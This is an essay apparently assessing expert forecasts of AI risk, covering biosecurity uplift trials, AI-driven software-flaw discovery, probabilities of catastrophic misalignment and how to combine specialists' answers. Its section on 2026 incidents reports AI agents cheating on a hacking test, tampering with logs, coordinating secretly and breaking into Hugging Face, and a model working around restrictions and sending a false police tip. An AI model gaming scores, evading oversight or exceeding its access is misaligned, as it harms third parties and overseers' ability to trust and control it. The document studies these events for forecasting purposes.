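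The share who try is the hardest number to check. Righetti assumes about three in ten million a year for people with those doctorates. No laboratory experiment can measure this share, and bioterrorism is too rare to give a reliable base rate. If the true shares were ten times lower in every group, both risk estimates would fall tenfold. The risk without the extra AI help is also much less certain than a sevenfold increase would suggest, since Righetti's 90% range for it is 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave similar medians, 0.1% without the extra help and 0.6% with it.

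AI companies now have some evidence about intent too. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's chatbot for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Such research can also have peaceful purposes, so somebody still has to judge what the scientists intended. And when people run a model on their own computers, no company can see what they ask it.

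### What biosecurity experts expected

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, contains the largest set of forecasts on this subject. In it, 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and also gave conditional forecasts. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and most had doctorates.

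| Assumption | Median expert's risk for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. The biologists could judge how hard the questions were for a virologist, but the date depended on how fast AI was improving at such questions. The superforecasters, who had no laboratory experience to bias them, also predicted too late a date.

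There are reasons to doubt the conditional forecasts. The median risk was slightly lower if AI let half of all non-experts make influenza than if AI did well on a written test, even though the first would be far more alarming. The median was 1.5% if AI passed the test, but a later survey, which began after o3 had passed it, asked 77 forecasters about a slightly broader event in the same year, and their median was 0.3% again. They were a different group, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people may expect AI passing a test to matter more when they imagine it than after it has happened.

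When the experts assumed that certain safeguards were in place, about nine-tenths of the increase in their forecasts disappeared. The safeguards were that companies kept the weights of their most advanced models private and protected the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A biosecurity specialist can say how much these measures would help if they worked, but judging whether they work partly requires the expertise of people whose job is to attack AI systems.

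The UK government's AI Security Institute employs such people. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two leading models released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to find a way round the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second's. The testers still got past the safeguards eventually on every system they tried. Safeguards are much weaker on models that anyone can download, because users can remove them. AISI put the best of those models four to eight months behind the leading private ones, so the experts' figure of 0.4% applies to a world with stricter rules than the present one.

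### Novices in a real laboratory

Written tests can't show how much AI helps someone do laboratory work. Researchers call this help uplift and measure it by how much AI raises a person's chance of success compared with other available tools. The first laboratory trials were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2025. One, by Anthropic, had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. The other had two groups of five, and the group with AI did somewhat better, but with so few people the difference could easily be luck.

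*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in summer 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work or told them which materials to use.

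Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few succeeded, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, which means AI might have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but they couldn't rule out that it had no effect.

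The participants' own impressions were a poor guide to how much AI helped. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The same kind of help looks far more impressive in tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices answered biology questions and did programming tasks, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. AISI found that AI raised non-experts' odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure 4.7-fold compared with the internet alone. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that the troubleshooting test appeared to settle doubts about whether AI's knowledge was practical. The Active Site trial is the best evidence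 that the test did not settle those doubts, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models.

### Who predicted the result

Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of participants in each group would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

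| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists did worst, and much of their error came from overestimating how well beginners would do without AI. They expected 30% of beginners to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the true figure. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how many small things they had to learn. The superforecasters knew less about laboratories, but may have started from how rarely beginners finish anything difficult in eight weeks.

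The groups were small, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. But of the 15 most accurate people across 12 questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts, and none were virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, that would happen less than 2% of the time. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off of 15 was arbitrary, so the result is suggestive at best.

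The biology experts therefore underestimated AI in the first survey and overestimated it in the second. They expected it to take much longer than it did to answer virologists' questions, and they expected those answers to help beginners more than they did. Someone who follows AI closely could have corrected the first error by extending a trend in test scores. The second was harder to avoid because, until this trial, nobody had watched a large number of beginners try to use AI in a laboratory.

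Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A change of this size seems about right, because the trial tested only one step towards an outbreak and didn't measure how many people want to cause an epidemic or whether anyone would stop them.

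### Whether the barrier is hands-on skill or bad advice

Many people took the result as a sign that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which comes only with practice. If so, better AI will help beginners only slowly. But bad advice from the models would have produced the same result, and AI companies can fix that quickly.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' chats and notebooks. In one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as choosing the right materials, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that just 29 had gone on to use the right materials and a suitable method. The success rate was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, so practical skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. If all 60 people who got as far as requesting materials had started with a workable approach and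 succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, because those who found the right approach may also have been better in the laboratory.

Rodriguez and colleagues say the 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), their colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that people in biosecurity rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience. But current models still make mistakes, and the best one scored 59.2% on *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests whether AI can change a laboratory procedure and follow the effects through the later steps.

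After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts allow for little improvement in the AI's advice. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, which is close agreement for a group whose median had just been five times too high. The forecasters had seen one another's answers and may have overcorrected.

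A repeat with current models would settle much of this. METR (2026) gives 15 percentage points of uplift as an example of a result that would matter for policy. If AI users' success rate rose to 20% or more while the internet group stayed near 5%, the need for tacit knowledge would no longer look like much protection, and the people who expected AI's progress to carry over into the laboratory would be right. Parry and colleagues' respondents said a result of 25% against 5% would raise their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. If the AI group still managed only 7%, the case that hands-on skill is a barrier would be much stronger. It would help to add a third group with correct instructions written by experts, because if those people failed too, bad advice couldn't be the reason.

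Such trials are slow. The first took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies launched four new leading models while it was running. METR suggests running one every six months. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection was still assessing its Beam model partly by asking novices to write plans without entering a laboratory. Its laboratory trials were at an early stage, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A repeat trial would also cover only beginners. Trained biologists may need less help to become dangerous, and nobody has run a comparable laboratory trial with them.

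### Software flaws and the people who exploit them

In computer security, AI agents can carry out some attacks without a person performing the steps, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Trials of human attackers may therefore understate the risk. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 157 people run between September 2025 and January 2026. As in biology, AI helped most with the early steps and made no clear difference to whether people completed a whole attack. With AI, the completion rate on the easiest attack was 18 percentage points higher for novices and five points higher for people with technical training. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks. Half of the people with AI had requests refused, which a determined attacker might avoid by using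 a model without safeguards.

AI's effect on the search for software flaws is much easier to see. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searches. Some of the growth is because more organisations can now file records, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks.

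The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, but the total number of flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has doubled too, from 670 to roughly 1,400. Zero Day Clock advises against dividing one count by the other, partly because growth in the number of organisations that file flaws affects only the total. Google's analysts, who count exploited flaws more narrowly, found 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. That is a yearly rate of about 210, or two-thirds more than the year before. Both counts of exploited flaws are rising, but neither measures how much damage the attacks did.

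An AI researcher who knew how fast models were improving at reading code could have foreseen the surge in software flaws found with AI. Predicting what attackers will do with those flaws takes other knowledge. A criminal who already has a reliable way into thousands of companies has little use for a new flaw in a program that few people run. Defenders know which programs are exposed to the internet and how long hospitals or banks take to install security updates. In July 2026, a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was so far helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

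Specialists also know which data to distrust. Published attack code can overstate the threat when used as an early sign. VulnCheck had reviewed 17,800 examples and write-ups by mid-August, close to the total for 2025, but *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that fakes written by AI had become common, and that the team most often rejected entries because they contained no attack code at all. Official lists, meanwhile, can miss real attacks. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting new flaws in a widely used medical records program within 24 hours of their listing in November. VulnCheck saw this because it runs decoy systems, but almost four weeks later, the US government's list of exploited flaws included none of these flaws.

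### Comparing the two groups' forecasts

Few people in either group have made forecasts that anyone can score. The closest example from AI specialists is the AI Digest survey, whose median forecast for a set of cybersecurity tasks was 20 points too low. AISI reported that the length of security tasks AI could complete was doubling at least every eight months, but warned readers not to treat its report as a forecast.

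In computer security, Google's Kelli Vanderlee said in September 2026 that AI-assisted discovery and exploitation would keep growing in the short to medium term. She was right about discovery, which rose from about 7,000 new flaws a month between January and August to roughly 16,000 a month between September and mid-November, according to estimates based on public trackers. But her forecast gave no number or date, so it would have come true whether discovery rose by 5% or doubled. The AI specialists gave a number, so readers can at least use the size of their error to adjust their next forecast.

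People who follow AI's abilities and security specialists differ most over whether attacks will grow as fast as discoveries of software flaws. Those who follow AI's abilities tend to expect that a model good at finding flaws will soon be good at exploiting them. Security specialists are more inclined to think that attackers' habits and defenders' patches will limit the damage, though Google's analysts already see hackers using AI to study patches and attack anyone who hasn't installed them.

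To settle the disagreement, forecasters could follow a fixed set of widely used programs through 2027, counting the flaws that attackers exploit within a week of publication and the share of vulnerable machines that owners patch in that week. If exploited flaws increase as fast as discovered ones and patching doesn't speed up, the AI specialists were right to worry. If discoveries double again while attacks on those programs stay level, the security specialists' view will look better. Each group should state its expected numbers beforehand, and someone outside both should collect the data, preferably from decoy systems as well as official lists.

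## Choosing experts on the risk of catastrophic misalignment

Biosecurity and computer security specialists can learn from at least a few past attacks, but there are no past cases of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by pursuing aims that its makers and users did not intend. Some people have experience with parts of such an event, such as training AI systems that misbehaved or managing wars or epidemics. Anyone looking for an expert on catastrophic misalignment therefore first has to decide what would count as expertise.

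### Telling who is an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He suggested looking at how well each expert argues and answers objections, how many other experts agree, what credentials each has, what interests might bias them, and how often each has been right before. Past accuracy may be the most useful of these, because people who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens on time.

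Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes. Track records on other questions are a poor substitute, because forecasters' short-run accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-run risks.

Agreement is weak evidence when people got their opinions from the same sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered a survey question about extinction. The 10% figure is twice the median that AI researchers gave. But the models were trained on much of the same human writing, so their answers are closer to one opinion than to 241. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of safety researchers who work at a few companies and read one another's essays.

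A company may play down the risk to reassure regulators or play it up to make its product sound powerful, and people who were already worried are more likely to go into safety research. A statement deserves more weight when it could harm the speaker's interests. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), for example, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

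Credentials are only useful if they are in the right subject. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish people who can do a science from people who can only discuss it competently. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a test reported in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist. Seven couldn't, and the other two picked Collins.

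Many AI researchers are unfamiliar with the arguments about misalignment. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning about the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people read more about them. Either way, experience of training neural networks doesn't guarantee that someone has considered the case for the risk.

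### Four links, with different experts

As with attacks by people, it helps to split the risk into links.

| Link | Whom to ask | What they have to go on |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems acquire unintended aims | alignment researchers, and AI researchers who train large models | experiments with present systems |
| Oversight fails to catch this | people who build monitoring systems or try to fool them, and people who study industrial accidents | tests of monitors, and failures in other industries |
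| The systems gain enough power to do catastrophic harm | computer security and defence specialists | what an attacker must control, and how hard it is to keep control |
| Society fails to recover | historians of disasters, emergency planners, superforecasters | past wars, epidemics and political crises |

Suppose a superforecaster gives these four links probabilities of 60%, 40%, 30% and 30%, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four is then about 2%. A safety researcher who gives 80%, 70%, 60% and 60% gets about 20%. Their estimates differ by at most a factor of two on each link, but their totals differ by a factor of nine. Asking them only for the total would make them look much further apart than they are, and would not show which link to discuss first.

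The assumptions matter because an AI system that can deceive its overseers is probably also good at breaking into computers. A security specialist who pictures today's models when answering the third question will give too low an estimate. The list could also miss a route to catastrophe, such as companies and governments gradually handing over so much control that no system needs to seize any.

Some useful experts know little about AI. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and found that engineers had seen damage to the shuttles' rubber seals on earlier flights, but came to accept it because the shuttles kept returning safely. Someone with that background could visit an AI company and check whether it tightens its rules after near misses or gets used to them.

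Historians can describe how societies recovered from the Black Death, which killed at least a third of the people in Europe. Their recovery is some reason to doubt that a disaster would be permanent. But unlike a plague, a hostile AI system might plan ahead to stop people from recovering, so wars may be the better comparison.

### The probabilities each group gives

The table includes figures for named insiders, taken from *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (The Jerusalem Post) and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026). The figures for groups are medians.

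| Who | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | the same | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, ESPAI 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none | 5% |
| AI researchers, ESPAI 2023 | the same, because people can't control AI | none | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | human extinction | ten years | over 10% |
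| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | human extinction caused by AI | none given | at least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | human extinction | none given | about 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | human extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | three years | reportedly 70% |

These numbers are not directly comparable. Williams's 70%, for instance, is the risk if nobody regulates AI or arranges a slowdown. If Williams thought there was a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would remove the danger, the overall risk would be 35%.

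The two ESPAI answers can't both be right, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered the two questions, but the samples were large, and Grace and colleagues found the same medians in 2022. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. When the researchers asked instead about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at everything, the median probability given for an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5% and the average was 9%.

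Wording had a much larger effect on the public. In a related study, college graduates gave a median estimate of 5% with one wording and about one in 15 million when the question included examples of unlikely events. Wording may affect AI researchers' answers less because they are used to numbers, but nobody knows how much less.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in ESPAI because many of its questions took what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Only 15% of invitees responded, so if many others declined for the same reason, the survey's median risk estimates are too high.

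"Catastrophe" can also mean something much milder than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. Losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina did that much damage. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be about 85% or more. The risks surely overlap, but no one can work out the overall risk until the experts estimate how much.

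In the XPT, experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a disaster, and much less about whether humanity would survive it. The interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* gives their estimates of the chance that a disaster from any cause will kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 as 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters. Their estimates for extinction were 6% and 1%, which suggests that experts think 30% of such disasters would end in extinction, and superforecasters 11%. For AI alone, the chances of a disaster were 12% and 2.1%, and the implied shares ending in extinction were 25% and 18%.

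The Institute for Security and Technology's (IST) *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security experts, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above their own threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. One respondent's threshold might be 1% and another's 20%, so the result doesn't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

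*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports an autumn 2026 survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, about 35% of ESPAI respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% had preferred faster progress. Opinion seems to have moved, though the questions weren't the same. But we can't infer researchers' risk estimates from these preferences, because someone who thinks the risk is 2% could reasonably want to slow down, and someone who thinks it is 20% could want to continue because they expect AI to cure diseases.

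### Whether these probabilities deserve any weight

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on anyone's probability of AI extinction. A reliable probability could come from a record of similar events or from a well-tested theory, but they think neither exists. Forecasters also can't earn trust on such questions by being right. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and someone who gave it 0.1% gets 0.000001, so their scores are almost the same even though one probability was ten times the other.

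Philip Tetlock's tournaments don't resolve this objection, because they mostly tested forecasts of events that happen fairly often. Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, admits that researchers don't know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. He argues for collecting them anyway because policymakers already rely on unstated forecasts, and stated ones are easier to challenge. A government that spends nothing on a risk, for example, is treating it as small. Both sides can be right if officials use the forecasts to find where people disagree and don't multiply the probabilities by eight billion lives to set a budget.

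Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argues more narrowly that superforecasters' views of AI risk should barely change anyone's mind. Larsen thinks superforecasters don't belong to any of the groups worth deferring to: people with a good record in this exact subject, people from a field like mathematics that reliably selects for being right, people whose arguments keep holding up when checked, and people who are honest and much smarter than the listener.

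The complaint about superforecasters' record is partly fair, since they were too cautious about AI progress in 2022. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI's test scores later exceeded what most forecasters, including the median expert, had predicted, so ruling out superforecasters on those grounds would mean ruling out many experts too.

Someone who replied to Larsen asked for an estimate of how far the record should move us. For the four AI results in XPT that later occurred, the domain experts' average probability was about 2.5 times the superforecasters'. Suppose we start by giving equal weight to a superforecaster's estimate of 1% and a researcher's estimate of 20%, which averages 10.5%. If we count the four results as a single piece of evidence favoring the researcher's view by a factor of 2.5, the average rises to about 15%. If we count them as four independent pieces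 of that strength, it rises to almost 20%. But if predicting AI progress well is no guide to whether AI will have dangerous aims, the average should stay at 10.5%. The answer depends mostly on whether it is a guide, which we can't tell from the record.

The same critic called part of Larsen's argument circular, because Larsen judges superforecasters' reasoning by beliefs about AI that they reject. Larsen answered that the real dispute is over which base rate to use. New technologies have never caused human extinction, but Larsen thinks AI is more like a new, smarter species.

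A former Metaculus employee supported Larsen, reporting that many professional forecasters had never heard the main arguments for AI risk and had little interest in them. That would be a serious failing, but it isn't true of all forecasters. Karger says that the 11 sceptics (mostly superforecasters) and 11 worried participants in the follow-up to XPT largely understood each other by the end, yet the worried group still put the risk by 2100 at around 25% and the sceptics at around 0.1%. Both groups thought that AI would almost certainly surpass people at most economically useful thinking by then. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of AI causing extinction or another very bad outcome, and the sceptics gave 30%, so the sceptics also saw a danger but expected it to take far longer to arrive.

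The case for consulting generalists is stronger on the political parts of the risk. Alignment researchers have no special knowledge of whether a president would shut down data centres after a disaster, or whether rival countries would cooperate. Political specialists have often predicted such things little better than well-informed outsiders. Superforecasters have a good record on political questions about the coming year, but they may assume that governments will have months to react. Before they estimate how governments would respond, they should hear from AI and security specialists how quickly AI systems could act.

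### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran AI agents through a hacking test called ExploitGym, each in an isolated computing environment (a sandbox). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators thought the main motive was to learn how the test was scored.

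These events support some earlier predictions. In 2023, 82% of ESPAI respondents expected that at least some AI systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals by 2043. They rated taking actions to gain power as the least likely of the survey's 11 traits. Alignment researchers had long argued that an AI system might seek access and resources in order to achieve some other goal. The agents broke into other people's computers to get a better score, which fits that argument well. It is less clear how far this applies outside hacking tests, since OpenAI had set the agents up to attack software.

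Anthropic's October disclosure is better evidence about ordinary work. The company reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a small version of Claude sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic has also published case studies in which agents altered records and hid changes to code. None of this proves that the models have lasting aims of their own, because a model could do all of it if training had rewarded finishing the task.

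The incidents also show oversight failing, at least for a time. The agents at OpenAI coordinated for days, and Philadelphia's police complained that it took two months for anyone to detect and report the false tip. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* is more reassuring. It describes a new monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and a review of internal tests that found no case of a model breaking out of a properly isolated sandbox, though the review would not include any cases the reviewers missed.

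One agent recognised the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and refused to join, according to a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong. If some agents reliably report others, oversight may be easier than the July incident suggests.

The superforecaster who started at 2% might respond by raising the first link from 60% to 90% and the second from 40% to 60%, which would bring the total to about 5%. Even certainty about both links would raise it only to 9%, because the incidents provide much less evidence about the other two. The agents gained access to some computers for a few days, which is far from holding power that people can't take back. Hubinger, who gives extinction more than a 10% chance within a decade, also thinks the risk from present models is low, according to Common Dreams.

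For the same reason, the incidents don't refute *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe. The report assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025, so a later model could do real damage without proving the report wrong.

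There is a little evidence about how society would respond. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the break-in. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that 55% to 77% of Americans in five polls thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but that the Trump administration had rejected calls for a slowdown. Responses to incidents that did limited damage may be a poor guide to how governments would act in a real emergency.

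The XPT follow-up identified one finding that would change both sides' estimates of the risk. The sceptics said theirs would rise from 0.1% to 1% if METR or a similar body concluded that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade attempts to switch them off. They put the chance of such a conclusion by 2030 at about 1%. A direct test could establish whether models have all three abilities, which an investigation of one week's hacking can't do. Before anyone runs that test, alignment researchers, security specialists and superforecasters should each state how likely they think the models are to show all three, and how much that result would change their estimate of the risk.

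## Combining specialists' answers into one forecast

Once each group of specialists has answered its part of a question, someone has to combine the answers. Suppose the question is still whether AI will do half of US office tasks by the end of 2032. Capability specialists give a 50% chance of rapid AI progress. Economists who study diffusion give a 40% chance that firms adopt AI quickly if progress is rapid. Policy specialists give a 70% chance that, if both happen, no law seriously limits AI's use. If these three conditions are enough to produce the outcome, this path has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 14%.

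AI could also reach the threshold without rapid progress if firms used more ordinary systems very heavily. Suppose the economists give fast uptake a 10% chance without rapid progress, and such uptake has a 40% chance of being both legal and sufficient. That adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 2 percentage points, for a total of 16%.

Now suppose somebody had asked the economists how likely fast uptake was without telling them to assume rapid progress. They also think rapid progress has an even chance, so they would have said 25%, halfway between 40% and 10%. Multiplying by 25% instead of 40% cuts the main path's probability from 14% to about 9%. This calculation counts the same doubts about AI progress twice, once in the capability specialists' 50% and again in the economists' 25%.

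### Answers that depend on one another

This mistake is easy to make when specialists work apart. The forecaster may email three specialists separately and leave out the assumptions to keep the questions short and readable. Or the forecaster may take the economists' number from a published survey, where it is usually unconditional.

Missing assumptions can also make a forecast too high. Policy specialists who picture today's economy may see little pressure to restrict office AI and give an 85% chance of no serious limits. If they pictured millions of clerks losing their jobs within two years, they might say 70%. Using the 85% would raise the main path's probability to 17%.

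Even when a question is carefully worded, specialists can make a subtler error by overlooking that the assumption is evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose an investment boom and a slump are equally likely, and rapid progress has an 80% chance in a boom and a 20% chance in a slump. If progress turns out to be rapid, the chance that there was a boom is 80%. Suppose also that, with rapid progress, fast uptake has a 45% chance in a boom and a 20% chance in a slump. Economists asked for the chance of fast uptake given rapid progress should then answer 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 20%, or 40%. If they assume rapid progress but still treat a boom and a slump as equally likely, they will answer 32.5%.

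To avoid these errors, the forecaster can send each group a short description of the world it should assume, including how that world probably came about. Asking for an overall forecast also helps, because it shows how likely the group thinks that world is. If the economists say 40% with rapid progress, 10% without it and 25% overall, their implied chance of rapid progress is (25 − 10)/(40 − 10), or 50%, which matches the capability specialists' estimate. If their overall answer were 16%, the implied chance would be only 20%. The forecaster would then know that the economists expect slower AI progress than the capability specialists do, and could keep the economists' 40% and 10% but leave the question of how fast AI will progress to people who study AI.

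### Whether splitting a question helps

Splitting a question into parts takes work and doesn't always improve the answer. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 people either a whole problem or the same problem in parts. Those given the parts did better, especially on subjects they knew little about.

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) suspected that breaking an estimate into parts helped only with numbers too large to picture. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked them to estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying. The table shows the factor by which people were typically wrong on some of these quantities.

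| Quantity | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|
| US car accidents a year | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting an estimate into parts helped with five of the six large numbers and hurt with three of the four small ones. For the number of Argentine immigrants, people disagreed about each part as much as they disagreed about the total, so splitting only added more estimates that could be wrong. Errors in the same direction also compound. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

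The experiment suggests that splitting a question into parts should help with quantities such as the number of AI chips in the world or the number of people able to build a virus. It provides less evidence about probabilities, which can't be wrong by a factor of 93 unless they are very small. The main reason to split an AI forecast is that different people know about different parts. MacGregor and Armstrong mention that possibility but didn't test it, because each participant estimated every part alone. They recommend comparing how widely people's answers vary for the whole and for the product of the parts, and using the direct answers if those vary less.

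A forecast can also go wrong by leaving out a path to the outcome. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the full diagram gave 7.8% to "all other problems". When three of the main causes were removed, that figure should have risen to about 47%, but the people who saw the shorter diagram gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics also fell well short. A forecaster who lists only one path to an outcome is likely to underestimate the others in the same way, which is why the 2 points for other paths need a separate question.

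### Long chains of probabilities

Leaving out paths is one of several reasons critics distrust forecasts that multiply the probabilities of many stages. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each about a 50% chance, for a combined chance of less than 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same method gave him only a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave him 74%. A candidate who survives four stages is probably stronger than people thought, so the chances for the remaining stages should rise.

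In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They split the question into a long chain of steps, gave each step a probability that assumed the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%. They thought that getting above 10% would require unreasonably high probabilities. But people are often reluctant to say 95% even when they should. If ten steps each have a 95% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all ten is 60%, but someone who cautiously says 85% for each will get 20%.

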